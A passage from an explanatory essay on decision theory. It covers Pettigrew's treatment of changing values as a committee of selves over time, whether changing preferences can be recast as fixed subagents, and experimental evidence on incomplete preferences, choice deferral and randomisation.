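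It is also hard to say what stays constant when someone's values change. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and she would find police work frustrating. But she has read studies suggesting that police training makes recruits value conformity more. If she joined, she would come to like the job. We might say that Aneri always wants to get whatever she endorses at the time, and that only the things she endorses will change.

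That makes her utility function constant, but Pettigrew thinks the theory leads to bad choices. A novelist might care intensely about having written a book, but only until she finishes it. She never gets what she wants while she still wants it, so on this theory she has no reason to write, although it seems reasonable to work towards something she values. The theory also implies that Aneri should join the police however much she had to change, as long as her new values fitted the police better than her present ones fit conservation.

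### Choosing who to become

An ordinary utility maximiser has another problem with Aneri's choice. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) explains that maximising expected utility requires knowing the utility of each act in each state of the world. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* that some choices leave us unable to supply these utilities. Having a child may teach Ingrid what it is like for her to be a parent, which she couldn't have known beforehand. It may also change what she values.

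One reply is that Ingrid can assign probabilities to the utilities parenthood might have for her. If remaining childless is worth 5 to her, and the reports of parents like her suggest a 60% chance that parenthood would be worth 10 and a 40% chance that it would be worth nothing, parenthood has an expected utility of 6. Paul objects that someone who bases such a personal choice on other people's reports is not choosing authentically, from her own point of view. Paul suggests that Ingrid could instead decide based on whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become.

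Even if the calculation is legitimate, it leaves out the change in Ingrid's values. The 10 might be how much she would value parenthood after becoming a parent, while she now values it at only 3. She couldn't work out which number to use by learning more about parenthood.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised this difficulty in 2006, in an essay on what she called big decisions. Such a decision changes the person who makes it and can't be undone. She knows this when she makes it, and the life she turned down continues to matter to her. The person before the decision and the person after it may have different standards, and each may think her own choice rational. Ullmann-Margalit therefore doubted that people can make big decisions by the ordinary standards of rational choice.

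Pettigrew finds something close to a solution in her essay, which is to ask which preferences the person would prefer to have. Someone who takes everything seriously but wishes he enjoyed a joke more has a reason to spend time with a frivolous friend. However, these higher-order preferences often change along with the others. Ingrid might now be glad that she doesn't want children, and later be equally glad that she does. It's also unclear why higher-order preferences should take priority when they conflict with ordinary ones. Someone who enjoys reality television but wishes he preferred Handel could resolve the conflict by learning to like Handel or by giving up the snobbish wish.

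### A committee spread over time

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. She should choose the act with the highest value of

$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a) \sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\, U_{s,i}(a),$$

where $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability she now gives to state $s$ if she performs $a$, $U_{s,i}(a)$ is the utility that self $i$ in that state gives to the result, and the weights $\alpha_{s,i}$ add up to 1 in each state. The formula uses only her present beliefs because all her selves want her to be right about the facts, and her present beliefs already take account of what her earlier selves learned. Her selves don't share a goal in the same way when it comes to values, so she has to combine them.

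This committee uses a weighted sum, like Harsanyi's, but its members exist at different times, and which members exist depends on what it decides. Ingrid's pay and interest subagents exist whichever job she takes, but the police officer who loves conformity will exist only if Aneri joins the police.

In Pettigrew's first version of Aneri's choice, police work is worth 3 to her now and would be worth 10 to her later self if she joined. Conservation is worth 5 both now and later. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of $\alpha$, police work scores $3\alpha + 10(1-\alpha)$ and conservation scores 5.

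| Weight on present self | Weight on future self | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 5/7 | 2/7 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 5 |

So she should join if her present self has a weight below 5/7. This threshold depends heavily on how well the job would suit her. Pettigrew first describes police work as fitting her new values only very slightly better than conservation fits her present ones. If police work were worth 5.5 to her later self instead of 10, she should join only if her present self had a weight below 0.2.

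Aneri would be glad of either choice, so the fact that she would be glad she joined the police does not favour joining. If she joined, her later self would value police work at 10 and conservation at only 1. If she chose conservation, her values would stay the same and she would still prefer it by 5 to 3. Under Pettigrew's rule, she compares how much each future self would value the life that self actually has, so she weighs the 10 against the 5, not against the 1.

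Another of Pettigrew's examples shows why this makes sense. One menu starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, then gives you the sorbet. The other starts with a pill that makes you hate both, but hate chocolate slightly less, then gives you the chocolate. The first menu is obviously better, even though it would leave you wishing you had the chocolate, while the second would leave you glad you didn't get the sorbet.

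### Do abandoned ambitions count?

Giving weight to past selves is harder to accept. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide partly based on what he wanted ten years ago. Derek Parfit once wanted above all to be a poet, and wondered whether this gave him any reason to write poems after he no longer wanted to be one.

Pettigrew's example is Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music and then lost interest. Now some friends want her to join their band, and a university has offered her a place to study physics. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that her past selves value the band at 10 and physics at 2, while her present and future selves value the band at 4 and physics at 8. The band has the higher weighted average if her past selves get more than a third of the total weight.

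Pettigrew argues that the preferences of past selves may deserve some weight by comparing Blandine with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up much of her own life to educate her. Roshni is undecided about university but knows that her grandmother wanted her to go, and it seems reasonable for her to let this decide the matter. Blandine's past selves also gave up time with friends to practise and to study at school, and she wouldn't have her university place without those sacrifices. Pettigrew goes further and argues that someone who justly benefits from such sacrifices can be obliged to give weight to the preferences of whoever made them, and more weight when the sacrifices were larger.

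Robert Nozick objected to similar principles by arguing that nobody can throw books into your house and then demand payment. Pettigrew answers that people can have obligations they never agreed to, some of which nobody may enforce.

A more serious difference between the cases is that Roshni's grandmother died still wanting her to go to university, while Blandine changed her mind. Pettigrew replies that if Blandine is a group of selves, none of them changed its mind either, because each past self kept its values for as long as it existed. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only someone who already accepts that a person is a committee of selves. If Blandine is one person who used to want something and no longer does, she can reasonably say that she has given up the ambition and has no obligation to give it any weight.

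Some apparent conversions may not be changes in values. A lifelong atheist, terrified on his deathbed, wants to call a priest. Pettigrew suspects that the man still holds his old values and that fear is tempting him to act against them. That would explain why he should refuse, without appealing to what his past selves would have wanted. Brenda, by contrast, found God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* when she expected to live for many years, and was fatally injured on her way home. Her values have changed, and it seems fine for her to call a priest.

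### Can a police officer and her younger self share a scale?

The weighted sum also requires Aneri's selves to measure utility on the same scale, with a common zero as well as a common unit. Ingrid's subagents needed only a common unit. Adding 5 to all the utilities of her pay subagent doesn't change her ranking of the jobs, because it raises every job's score equally. But adding 5 to all the utilities of Aneri's police self raises only the police career's score, because that self doesn't exist in the other future. With a weight of 0.8 on the present, police work rises from 4.4 to 5.4 and beats conservation.

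Scaling each self's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1 would provide both, but it makes utilities depend on a person's imagination. If Michael keeps thinking up worse tortures, each new one becomes the 0 on his scale, and his utility for a lemon ice cream rises. John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in another person's place and asking whose situation one would prefer. That is difficult when the other person is a future self with unfamiliar values, and Paul denies that we can do it for transformative choices.

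We could also look for two outcomes that Aneri values exactly as much after she joins as before. Her opinion of ice cream presumably doesn't change, but a complete outcome also includes her career, and she will value every outcome in which she is a police officer more than she used to.

Pettigrew's solution is to compare how much an option's value changes with how much two options differ in value. On Aneri's present scale, police work is worth 3 and conservation 5, a difference of 2. Suppose that, once she is an officer, she judges that police work has gained three and a half times that difference and conservation has lost twice that difference. On the old scale, police work is then worth 3 + 7 = 10 to her new self and conservation 5 − 4 = 1.

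This requires her to remember accurately how much she used to care about something, which people may do badly once their feelings about it have changed. She also needs the answer before she joins. She could ask serving officers to make the comparison for themselves, but then Paul's objection to choosing based on other people's reports applies again.

### The attraction of easily satisfied desires

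If every self has equal weight, the rule can recommend learning to love whatever one is stuck with. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection. Suppose a woman lives under an oppressive government. If she becomes an activist, she can improve her society enough to make life in it worth 6 to her past, present and future selves. If she does nothing, it stays at 2 for her past and present selves, but she can train her future self to approve of it. With equal weights, she should do this if her future self would value life under the oppression at more than 14, since

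$$\frac{2 + 2 + 14}{3} = 6.$$

Pettigrew finds this conclusion monstrous. One reply is to give no weight to a self whose values are morally impermissible. This deals with the case of the woman who comes to love oppression, but not the case of someone who gives up a harmless ambition because another would be easier to satisfy. Pettigrew's more general reply is to give a self less weight the more its values differ from the present self's, counting only values that bear on the decision. This follows Parfit's idea that we have more reason to care about future selves who share our memories, beliefs and values than about those who share only our name and body.

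Whether this works depends on how quickly the weight falls. In a second version of Aneri's choice, conservation is worth 6 to all her selves, while police work is worth 2 to her past and present selves and 18 to her future one. She should join if her future self's weight is greater than 0.25. Suppose it is 0.24, so she shouldn't join. Now imagine that the training is more effective and her future self values police work at 34, which doubles the distance from her present value of 2. If the weight halves to 0.12, police work scores 5.84, as before, and she still shouldn't join. But if the weight falls only to 0.15, police work scores 6.8, and she should. Pettigrew's claim that larger utilities and smaller weights will balance out is therefore true only if the weight falls at least as fast as the distance grows.

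The reply also treats all distant values alike. A selfish man considering a year of voluntary work may expect it to make him much kinder, but his kinder self would get a low weight for the same reason as a self who had sold out. Pettigrew could say that the man might already want to be kinder, but this would give higher-order preferences a special role, which Pettigrew rejected in response to Ullmann-Margalit.

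Weights that favour the present self also change as time passes. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity when he retires. He likes the idea now, but knows that by then he will want to leave the money to his children. Suppose he values giving the money away at 8 now and 3 at retirement, and keeping it at 4 now and 9 at retirement.

| Weights | Give | Keep | Decision |
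|---|---|---|---|
| Today, with 0.7 on his present self | 6.5 | 5.5 | Give |
| At retirement, with 0.7 on his retired self | 4.5 | 7.5 | Keep |
| Equal at both times | 5.5 | 6.5 | Keep |

If Fernando always favours whichever self is making the decision, he will sign the agreement today and would pay to escape it at retirement. Equal weights would make him consistent, but he would never sign, and the Stoic objection would return. Pettigrew prefers to let the weights change, and argues that being exploitable in this way doesn't make Fernando irrational.

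## Can each model be rewritten as the other?

Pettigrew describes a person whose tastes change as a committee of past, present and future selves. This suggests that changing preferences and fixed subagents might sometimes describe the same behaviour. Wentworth gives a general recipe for rewriting changing preferences as fixed subagents, which moves whatever changes from the preferences to the description of the options.

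Suppose Ingrid is travelling. If she has just come from Washington, she prefers New York to Boston, but if she has just come from Philadelphia, she prefers Boston to New York. An observer who writes down only the cities will find that she prefers each to the other. That is a cycle, so no committee under the unanimity rule fits it. Now split New York into two states, according to where she came from:

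```
New York after Philadelphia → Boston → New York after Washington
```

The cycle is gone, but the arrows now imply that she prefers one New York to the other. Wentworth holds that she can't have such a preference, because no move could change where she came from. Splitting Boston as well solves this, since the four states then form two separate pairs, which a committee of two can represent.

| Full state | Subagent C | Subagent D |
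|---|---|---|
| Boston after Washington | 0 | 2 |
| New York after Washington | 1 | 3 |
| New York after Philadelphia | 2 | 0 |
| Boston after Philadelphia | 3 | 1 |

Both subagents prefer New York after Washington and Boston after Philadelphia. They disagree about every pair of states with different histories, so Ingrid has a preference gap between the two states in each such pair.

However, either subagent alone could predict all these choices, since nobody can offer Ingrid a different past. Splitting the states is enough to explain them, just as "a pie when hungry" was enough to explain her lunches. The second subagent changes the predictions only if she can choose her route. The committee then predicts that a slightly cheaper ticket through Philadelphia might not determine which way she goes.

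Wentworth points out that we can add a hidden state, an internal variable the observer doesn't see, whenever someone's choices depend on the past. This makes the recipe very general, perhaps too general. The professor in Gustafsson's example paid $60 to get her own contract back. If we count "full professor after three swaps" as a different state from "full professor before any swaps", her preferences no longer contain a cycle, and she finishes at the top of her ranking with $60 less. The recipe is more informative when there is independent evidence of the hidden state.

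### A market's hidden state

The market in which Alice and Bob traded peppers and mushrooms has such a hidden state, the distribution of wealth between them. With the utilities Wentworth gave them, Alice spends two thirds of her money on peppers and one third on mushrooms, and Bob does the reverse. Suppose they have $900 between them, all of it Alice's on one day and all of it Bob's on another.

| Who has the money | Price of a pepper | Price of a mushroom | The market buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
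|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | $1.10 | $1.00 | 545 peppers, 300 mushrooms | $875 |
| Bob | $1.00 | $1.10 | 300 peppers, 545 mushrooms | $875 |

On each day, Alice and Bob together could have bought the other day's basket and had about $25 left. A single buyer who made these choices and always wanted more of both goods would have to prefer each basket to the other. No utility function over the total quantities allows this, although Alice and Bob each have an ordinary utility function.

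In economics, a representative agent is a single buyer who could stand in for the whole market. Jackson and Yariv (2018) explain in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that Gorman worked out the relevant condition in the 1950s. For total demand to depend only on total income, everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way. Alice would spend 67 cents of it on peppers and Bob would spend 33 cents, so moving a dollar from one to the other changes the total demand for peppers.

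Wealth can pass between Alice and Bob, whereas Ingrid can't change which cities she has come from. Alice and Bob will each veto a transfer that only makes them poorer. The market therefore has a preference gap between distributions of wealth, unless the two can make the kind of deal Soares described.

### Did he form a preference or have a gap all along?

A boy who grows up in Manchester supports United and turns down a small reward for switching to Liverpool. If he had grown up in Liverpool, he would have supported Liverpool and refused to switch to United. We could say that his upbringing formed his preference, or that he always had a gap between the clubs, with one subagent for each, and his upbringing only determined which club he started with.

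The two descriptions agree about the adult fan's refusal but can disagree about other choices.

| Choice | Upbringing formed the preference | Gap all along, with vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces his United season ticket with a Liverpool one, then offers to swap it back | He swaps back at once, and might pay to | He keeps the Liverpool ticket |
| At ten, his family will move to Liverpool unless he gives up his bicycle | He may give it up to remain a United fan | His subagents can't agree to pay, so he moves |
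| Before he cares about either club, he can choose a city, and one comes with a small reward | The reward decides it if he is otherwise indifferent | The reward need not decide it |

His choice about the bicycle would be good evidence of a formed preference only if he gives it up. If he keeps it, he may just expect to enjoy supporting Liverpool as much, like the person who orders chocolate ice cream on Monday for Friday. The committee prediction also depends on treating the move as the current state. If staying in Manchester is the current state, the United subagent can veto the move.

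The season ticket is a clearer test. A gap makes him keep whatever he has from the moment he has it, while an attachment formed over years shouldn't reverse in an afternoon. But a modeller could still defend the changing-preference model by saying that the holder becomes attached to any ticket as soon as he gets it. The test is useful only if the modeller has said beforehand how long an attachment takes to form.

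### From a committee to changing preferences

It is easier to go the other way. Suppose a committee lets one member decide in each context, and write $k(c)$ for the member in charge in context $c$. The person then chooses as if she had the utility function

$$u(x; c) = u_{k(c)}(x).$$

Suppose Ingrid is choosing between health plans. A subagent that cares about price decides when she is at her office, and one that cares about coverage decides when she is at her sister's house. An observer would see her preference change with her location. We can also start with that changing preference and create one subagent for each location. The two models then make identical predictions, so we can't use her choices to distinguish them.

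In *Choice via Dual Ownership*, Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026) study committees of this kind with two members. An ownership rule assigns each menu to one member, who picks their favourite option. In one of their examples, a person's quick self chooses between pairs of options and a more contemplative self chooses from longer menus. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi deliberately leave open whether the members are people, selves or considerations.

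Members who share control can also make a person's tastes appear to change. This can happen when their weights shift, as Critch and Russell's robot showed, but also when the weights are fixed and an observer assumes too simple a utility function. Relative risk aversion measures how much someone dislikes gambling a given proportion of what they have. Suppose one subagent has a relative risk aversion of 0.2 and another 0.8, whatever the stakes, and the committee adds their utilities with equal weights. Jackson and Yariv's formula for shared rewards then gives the committee a risk aversion of 0.5 for a reward of 1 but only about 0.24 for a reward of 100. An observer who assumed that risk aversion was constant would think that the person became more willing to take risks as the stakes rose.

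### How many rankings does it take to explain anything?

If every context can have its own subagent, the committee can explain any pattern of choices. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) consider someone who picks one option from every possible menu. They count the rankings needed so that each choice is the best on its menu according to at least one of them, and show that $N-1$ rankings are always enough for $N$ options.

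Their three-option example comes from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs. Suppose he also picks steak over frog's legs and chicken over frog's legs. No single ranking fits, because it would have to put steak above chicken for one menu and below it for another. To find two that do, take a dish he does not choose from the full menu, such as chicken. For each of the other dishes, make a ranking with that dish at the top and chicken next:

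- steak, chicken, frog's legs
- frog's legs, chicken, steak

The second ranking explains why he orders chicken when the only options are chicken and steak, and the first explains everything else. The same proof works for any number of options. When he chooses a dish other than chicken, the ranking with that dish at the top explains his choice. When he chooses chicken, some other dish must be missing from the menu, and chicken is the best remaining option in the ranking with the missing dish at the top.

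There are 24 ways to choose one dish from each of the four menus that contain at least two of these dishes. Only six fit a single ranking, but all 24 fit some pair of rankings. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) calls the model non-testable for this reason.

The rankings also needn't resemble anything the diner wants. One of the two above puts frog's legs first, though he never orders them. A more natural explanation is that a restaurant serving frog's legs is probably good enough to cook a steak properly. This explanation also uses two rankings, one for good restaurants and one for ordinary ones, and fits the same choices.

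Kalai and colleagues therefore look for the smallest number of rankings that fits the choices, and they consider the explanation less meaningful when that number is larger. As the number of options $N$ grows, the proportion of possible choice patterns that fewer than $N-1$ rankings can explain approaches zero. So when there are many options, a model limited to a few rankings rules out nearly all choice patterns, and a fit is impressive.

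Counting rankings can be misleading, though, if the members compromise. Suppose a voter always picks the median candidate on a scale from left to right. Kalai and colleagues suggest that balancing two opposed considerations may explain this better than a long list of rankings. If a single ranking must determine each choice, explaining the voter's choices among 100 candidates takes more than 40 rankings and possibly as many as 91, while explaining the choices of someone who always orders the second-cheapest of 100 wines takes seven. The number of subagents we find therefore depends on how we assume they make decisions.

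Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that even when a researcher specifies exactly how the selves' preferences combine, the model typically has no testable implications unless the number of selves is limited. They measure irrationality by counting violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that someone who picks an option from a long menu also picks it from any shorter menu that still includes it. The diner violates this condition once, by ordering chicken instead of steak from the shorter menu. The range of choices that a committee is guaranteed to explain grows in proportion to the number of selves.

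Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019), in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*, turned this idea into a method for predicting what people choose online. Their guarantee requires about five extra scoring functions, which serve as the selves, for each group of menus where violations occur. Adding selves helps only if the weights or the scores depend on the menu, because summing fixed scores with fixed weights still produces a single ranking.

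### Wants or mistakes?

Both families of models assume that when Ingrid spent her pension money, some part or version of her wanted to. She may instead have made a mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't settle which is true. The paper divides an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases and errors. Any reward function can explain any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

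| What Ingrid wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| A good pension | Well in January, badly in March |
| Weekends away | Badly in January, well in March |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed script |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the last three explanations are among the simplest available, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces each one, so we can't dismiss them as contrived. The three need little more than a list of what she does, whereas a realistic account also has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a realistic account gives another that is about as simple, but in which she wants the opposite.

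These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, and the claim that realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. But collecting more data wouldn't help, because the argument holds even if the observer knows what Ingrid would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. For example, we might assume that a calm choice reveals more about what Ingrid wants than one made under temptation. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they presumably already share some assumptions like this.

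### What could count against each model?

A committee model becomes testable once we limit the number of members and fix how they decide. Suppose one member at a time has full control over what a diner orders. He orders chicken from a menu of chicken, steak and fish. When the restaurant adds frog's legs, he orders steak, and when it adds oysters as well, he orders fish. A member who chose fish from the longest menu would also have chosen it from the two shorter ones, so someone else must have made those choices. A member who chose steak from the middle menu would also have chosen it from the shortest, so a third member must have chosen the chicken. A committee of two therefore can't produce these choices.

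Bhardwaj and LiCalzi use choices with this structure to compare their model with another, in which a person uses one set of preferences to make a shortlist and another to choose from it. The second model can explain these choices with two sets of preferences, so the diner's choices are consistent with two subagents who work in sequence, but not with two who take turns.

We can make the test stricter by limiting how control passes between the members. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi let control change hands at most once as a menu grows, as when a parent lets a child decide only small matters. Suppose the diner orders chicken from two dishes, steak when the restaurant adds a third, and chicken again when it adds a fourth. Two members could explain these choices if control can pass back and forth, but not if it can change only once. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi prove that a person's choices fit the stricter model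 exactly when no sequence of growing menus contains more than one such change.

For changing preferences, the corresponding restriction is a law of change stated in advance. The economist Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Induced Preferences*, studies people whose tastes adapt to what they have. If someone living in Berlin would prefer Paris, then she still prefers Paris once she has settled there. *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* gives a simple argument for why such a person might never go round in circles. Write $\rho(x)$ for the tastes she acquires by living with $x$, and suppose that we can measure her satisfaction $U$ and that nothing suits life with $x$ better than those tastes. If she moves from $x$ to $y$ because she prefers it, then

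$$U(x; \rho(x)) < U(y; \rho(x)) \le U(y; \rho(y)).$$

Each move leaves her more satisfied once she has adapted, so no series of moves can bring her back to the start.

Von Weizsäcker reaches the same conclusion without measuring satisfaction. He considers someone choosing quantities of goods and assumes that her preferences are continuous, that she always wants more, and that her tastes vary in a regular way. If her long-run choices also don't depend on her initial tastes, then over the long run she behaves as if she had a single fixed utility function $V$, even though her tastes change. $V(y) > V(x)$ holds exactly when a series of improvements leads from $x$ to $y$.

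This lets us distinguish adaptation from a gap. Suppose Ingrid refuses to swap her bank job for the museum all at once, but agrees to spend one day a week there, then two, and eventually all five. She could do this if her tastes adapt. A committee with fixed utilities and vetoes can't, just as it couldn't accept two pizza toppings one at a time but refuse both at once.

Adaptation doesn't always rule out cycles. Here is a version of a counterexample from *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, with three jobs in place of three baskets of goods.

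| Where she has been working | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Museum | Bank | School |
| Museum | School | Museum | Bank |
| School | Bank | School | Museum |

Her tastes are adaptive, since she never comes to prefer the job she left to the one she moved to. Yet she goes from the bank to the museum, to the school, and back to the bank, and someone could charge her a small fee for each move. Adding her current tastes to the description of each job would remove the cycle from her preferences, but she would still pay the fees. Tastes that settle down in a fixed environment can also produce cyclical or irregular choices when prices respond to them, as *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing* (Day, 1986) shows.

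Economists have tested laws of change against records of what people buy. Ian Crawford, for example, developed a test for habit formation, in which past consumption affects what people want now. The data can reject the model, but it fits with modest allowances for differences in the prices and interest rates that people face. When no law is available, Adams, Blundell and colleagues, in *Prices versus preferences*, calculate the smallest change in tastes that would explain someone's purchases, much as Kalai and colleagues look for the smallest number of rankings. They use this method to ask how much of the change in tobacco consumption came from prices and how much from changes in how much people wanted to smoke.

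## Do people's choices look divided or unstable?

Purchase records can show that someone's choices changed, but the shopper's income, needs and information may have changed too. In an experiment, researchers can hold most of this constant and ask the same person about the same options again. People often answer differently the second time. They may have several subagents or a changing preference, or they may have one stable preference and choose a little at random.

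### How much could be noise?

Most people's choices are at least slightly inconsistent. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget between three assets. Each asset paid out in one of three possible states of the world, and the prices changed each round. Suppose Ingrid buys portfolio A when B would have cost less, and buys B when A would have cost less. No utility function that always favours more money fits both choices. Only 20 of the 154 people (13%) avoided every cycle of this kind.

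Most of the cycles involved only small savings, though. If B would have saved Ingrid only 5% of her budget the first time, and A only 5% the second, the conflict disappears once we ignore savings that small. If we ignore savings of up to 10%, the choices of at least 68% of the subjects were consistent with some utility function.

Random-utility models describe this sort of behaviour. In the simplest version, a person has fixed utilities but makes errors, and the errors are more common when two options are close in value. A standard formula is

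$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(x)-u(y))}}.$$

She picks x half the time if the utilities are equal, 73% of the time if x is better by 1, and 95% of the time if x is better by 3. In another version, she makes no errors but draws a new ranking each time she chooses. Tversky, quoted by Cailloux and Destercke, wrote in 1969 that inconsistent choices seem to reflect "momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process". We could equally describe a person who draws her ranking at random as having changing preferences or as a committee that lets a randomly chosen member decide.

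Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that when people give different answers to a repeated risky choice, researchers often treat this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. A random-utility model with fixed utilities also predicts such answers. Evidence for a committee or a change in preferences has to include a pattern that random errors wouldn't produce.

### Refusing both swaps

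Ingrid's refusal to swap either job for the other is such a pattern, and Jack Knetsch found a similar one in 1989. He gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap. 89% of the mug group kept the mug, and 90% of the chocolate group kept the chocolate. In a third group, given a free choice, 56% took the mug. If the groups were alike, at least 79% of the students would have kept whichever item they were given (89 + 90 − 100 = 79).

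A committee with vetoes would produce a bias towards whatever a person happens to be holding, and so would preferences that shift towards one's possessions, but random errors around one ranking would not. The bias depends on the circumstances, though. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler made it disappear by changing how they handed out the goods and how people announced their decisions, and John List found little of it among experienced sports card dealers. A committee with permanent vetoes should be less sensitive to such details.

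Knetsch's students might also have been indifferent and not bothered to swap. Later experiments therefore let people avoid choosing, in a setup where indifferent people behave differently from people with a preference gap.

| What the experimenter offers | Someone who is indifferent | Someone with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the choice, or commit now for a small bonus | Takes the bonus | May postpone |
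| A list of lotteries that get steadily worse, with a coin toss available for each choice | Tosses at most once | May toss several times |
| The answers "the same" and "I don't know" | "The same" | "I don't know" |

### Paying to put off a choice

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, had people choose between a sure sum and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. Participants could commit to one option immediately or wait until a second session a week later. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, explains that a small bonus for committing ruled out indifference as a reason for waiting, because anyone who found the options equally good would take either one with the bonus.

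To measure the width of a gap, Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, divide the range of sure sums that the person can't rank against the lottery by the difference between the lottery's prizes. If someone can't rank a lottery with prizes of $0 and $20 against any sum from $7 to $10, the measure is 3/20, or 15%. Danan and Ziegelmeyer found that the average width was significantly above zero and about the same for more and less risky lotteries.

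This fits a committee whose members disagree about how much risk to take. But a person might also postpone because she expects her tastes to change by next week and wants to choose once she knows what they are. Danan assumes that people postpone exactly when they are undecided. Without that assumption, the results fit changing preferences just as well.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) showed students at the University of St Andrews all 26 possible menus of two or more real headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose each time, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each student, and the student made a final choice from it. One student in four won the chosen headset. Winners who had postponed on that menu lost £1 of their £7 payment in one experiment and 50p of £8 in the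 other. Winners who had changed their minds lost much more.

Of the 154 students who could postpone, 35% did so at least once, and those students postponed on about half the menus. Having the option to postpone seemed to make the choices students did make more consistent.

| | Had to choose | Could postpone |
|---|---|---|
| Students with no inconsistent choices | 57% of 128 | 71% of 154 |
| The same, among the most indecisive third by questionnaire | 47% | 78% |
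| The same, among the most decisive third | 70% | 72% |

If someone with a gap in her preferences has to choose, she may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, which would explain why only the indecisive students benefited from postponing. But a student who postpones also makes fewer choices, so she has fewer chances to contradict herself. A simulated student choosing at random from the same menus was consistent 10% of the time if allowed to postpone, and almost never otherwise. Subtracting these rates from the real students' rates cuts the overall difference in consistency from 14 percentage points to 4.

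The students who had to choose also became more consistent as they went along, so some of them may have been working out what they liked. In the first experiment, 58 of the 147 students who could postpone did so at least once when only one headset was on the menu, so they can't have been torn between two headsets. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left these students out of the main analysis, but the *Supplement to “Choice, deferral, and consistency”* (2022) shows that including them gives nearly the same result, 56% against 72%.

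For 81% of the students who postponed, a model that allows gaps in preferences fitted better than a utility function, and for 30% it fitted perfectly. In this model, a person chooses only if one option is at least as good as everything else on the menu. This is good evidence that postponing follows a pattern, though the model fits better partly because it allows postponement at all, whereas an ordinary utility maximiser never postpones.

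### Letting a coin decide

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015), students at Maastricht University made 21 choices between two urns. One had an unknown mix of red and black balls. The other had a known mix, and the chance of winning €15 from it fell from 100% to 0% in steps of five percentage points. Each time, the student could pick an urn or let a fair random device decide.

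Suppose Ingrid thinks the unknown urn is exactly as good as a 40% chance of winning. She should take the known urn when it gives her a 45% chance, take the unknown urn when the known one gives her 35%, and be indifferent at 40%, so she should toss the coin at most once. If one of her subagents puts the unknown urn's chance at 33% and another puts it at 47%, they disagree at 35%, 40% and 45%, so she might toss three times.

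Cettolin and Riedl excluded students who had turned down a sure win or accepted a sure loss, leaving 35 of 55. Of these, 48% used the coin at least twice, usually in neighbouring choices. The researchers then ran two variations of the experiment with new groups of students.

- **A sure payment.** They replaced the unknown urn with €7.50 for certain. Of 40 students, 90% now used the coin at most once, so the earlier tosses weren't just carelessness about options of similar value.
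- **A bigger prize.** They raised the unknown urn's prize to €20. If Ingrid values money in proportion to its amount, her subagents now disagree at 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. Students did toss more often at 55% and 60%. They also tossed more often overall, 2.6 times against 2.1 on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

A person with complete preferences might also like the coin, because it spreads her bets between the two urns. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) reports a further experiment that separated the two motives by asking people who had repeatedly chosen the toss to pay a small amount for it. About half never would, as we'd expect if they had a gap in their preferences and only wanted to avoid deciding. About a third always would, which suggests that they liked randomising. The others' behaviour fitted both explanations.

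So perhaps a quarter of all the students showed clear signs of a gap. Even the students who paid might have a different kind of committee, since one that maximises the product of its members' gains, like the one choosing between the sea and the mountains, strictly prefers a fair toss. But we can also explain a liking for spreading bets without subagents.

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a stricter test, which counts choices as evidence of gaps in preferences only if they are impossible under broad classes of complete preferences, including ones that favour spreading bets. Even these flexible models often couldn't explain choices that violated expected utility theory. Indifference, a preference for spreading bets, and gaps in preferences all contributed to people's deliberate use of chance.

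### Asking people whether they know

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people report gaps in their preferences directly. They recruited 639 people online to compare bets on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each pair, people could say that they ranked one bet higher, ranked the two the same, or didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each person's preferences from the answers and sometimes used the estimate to choose a bet for that person. The estimate left out any pair answered "I don't know", so people had a reason not to guess.

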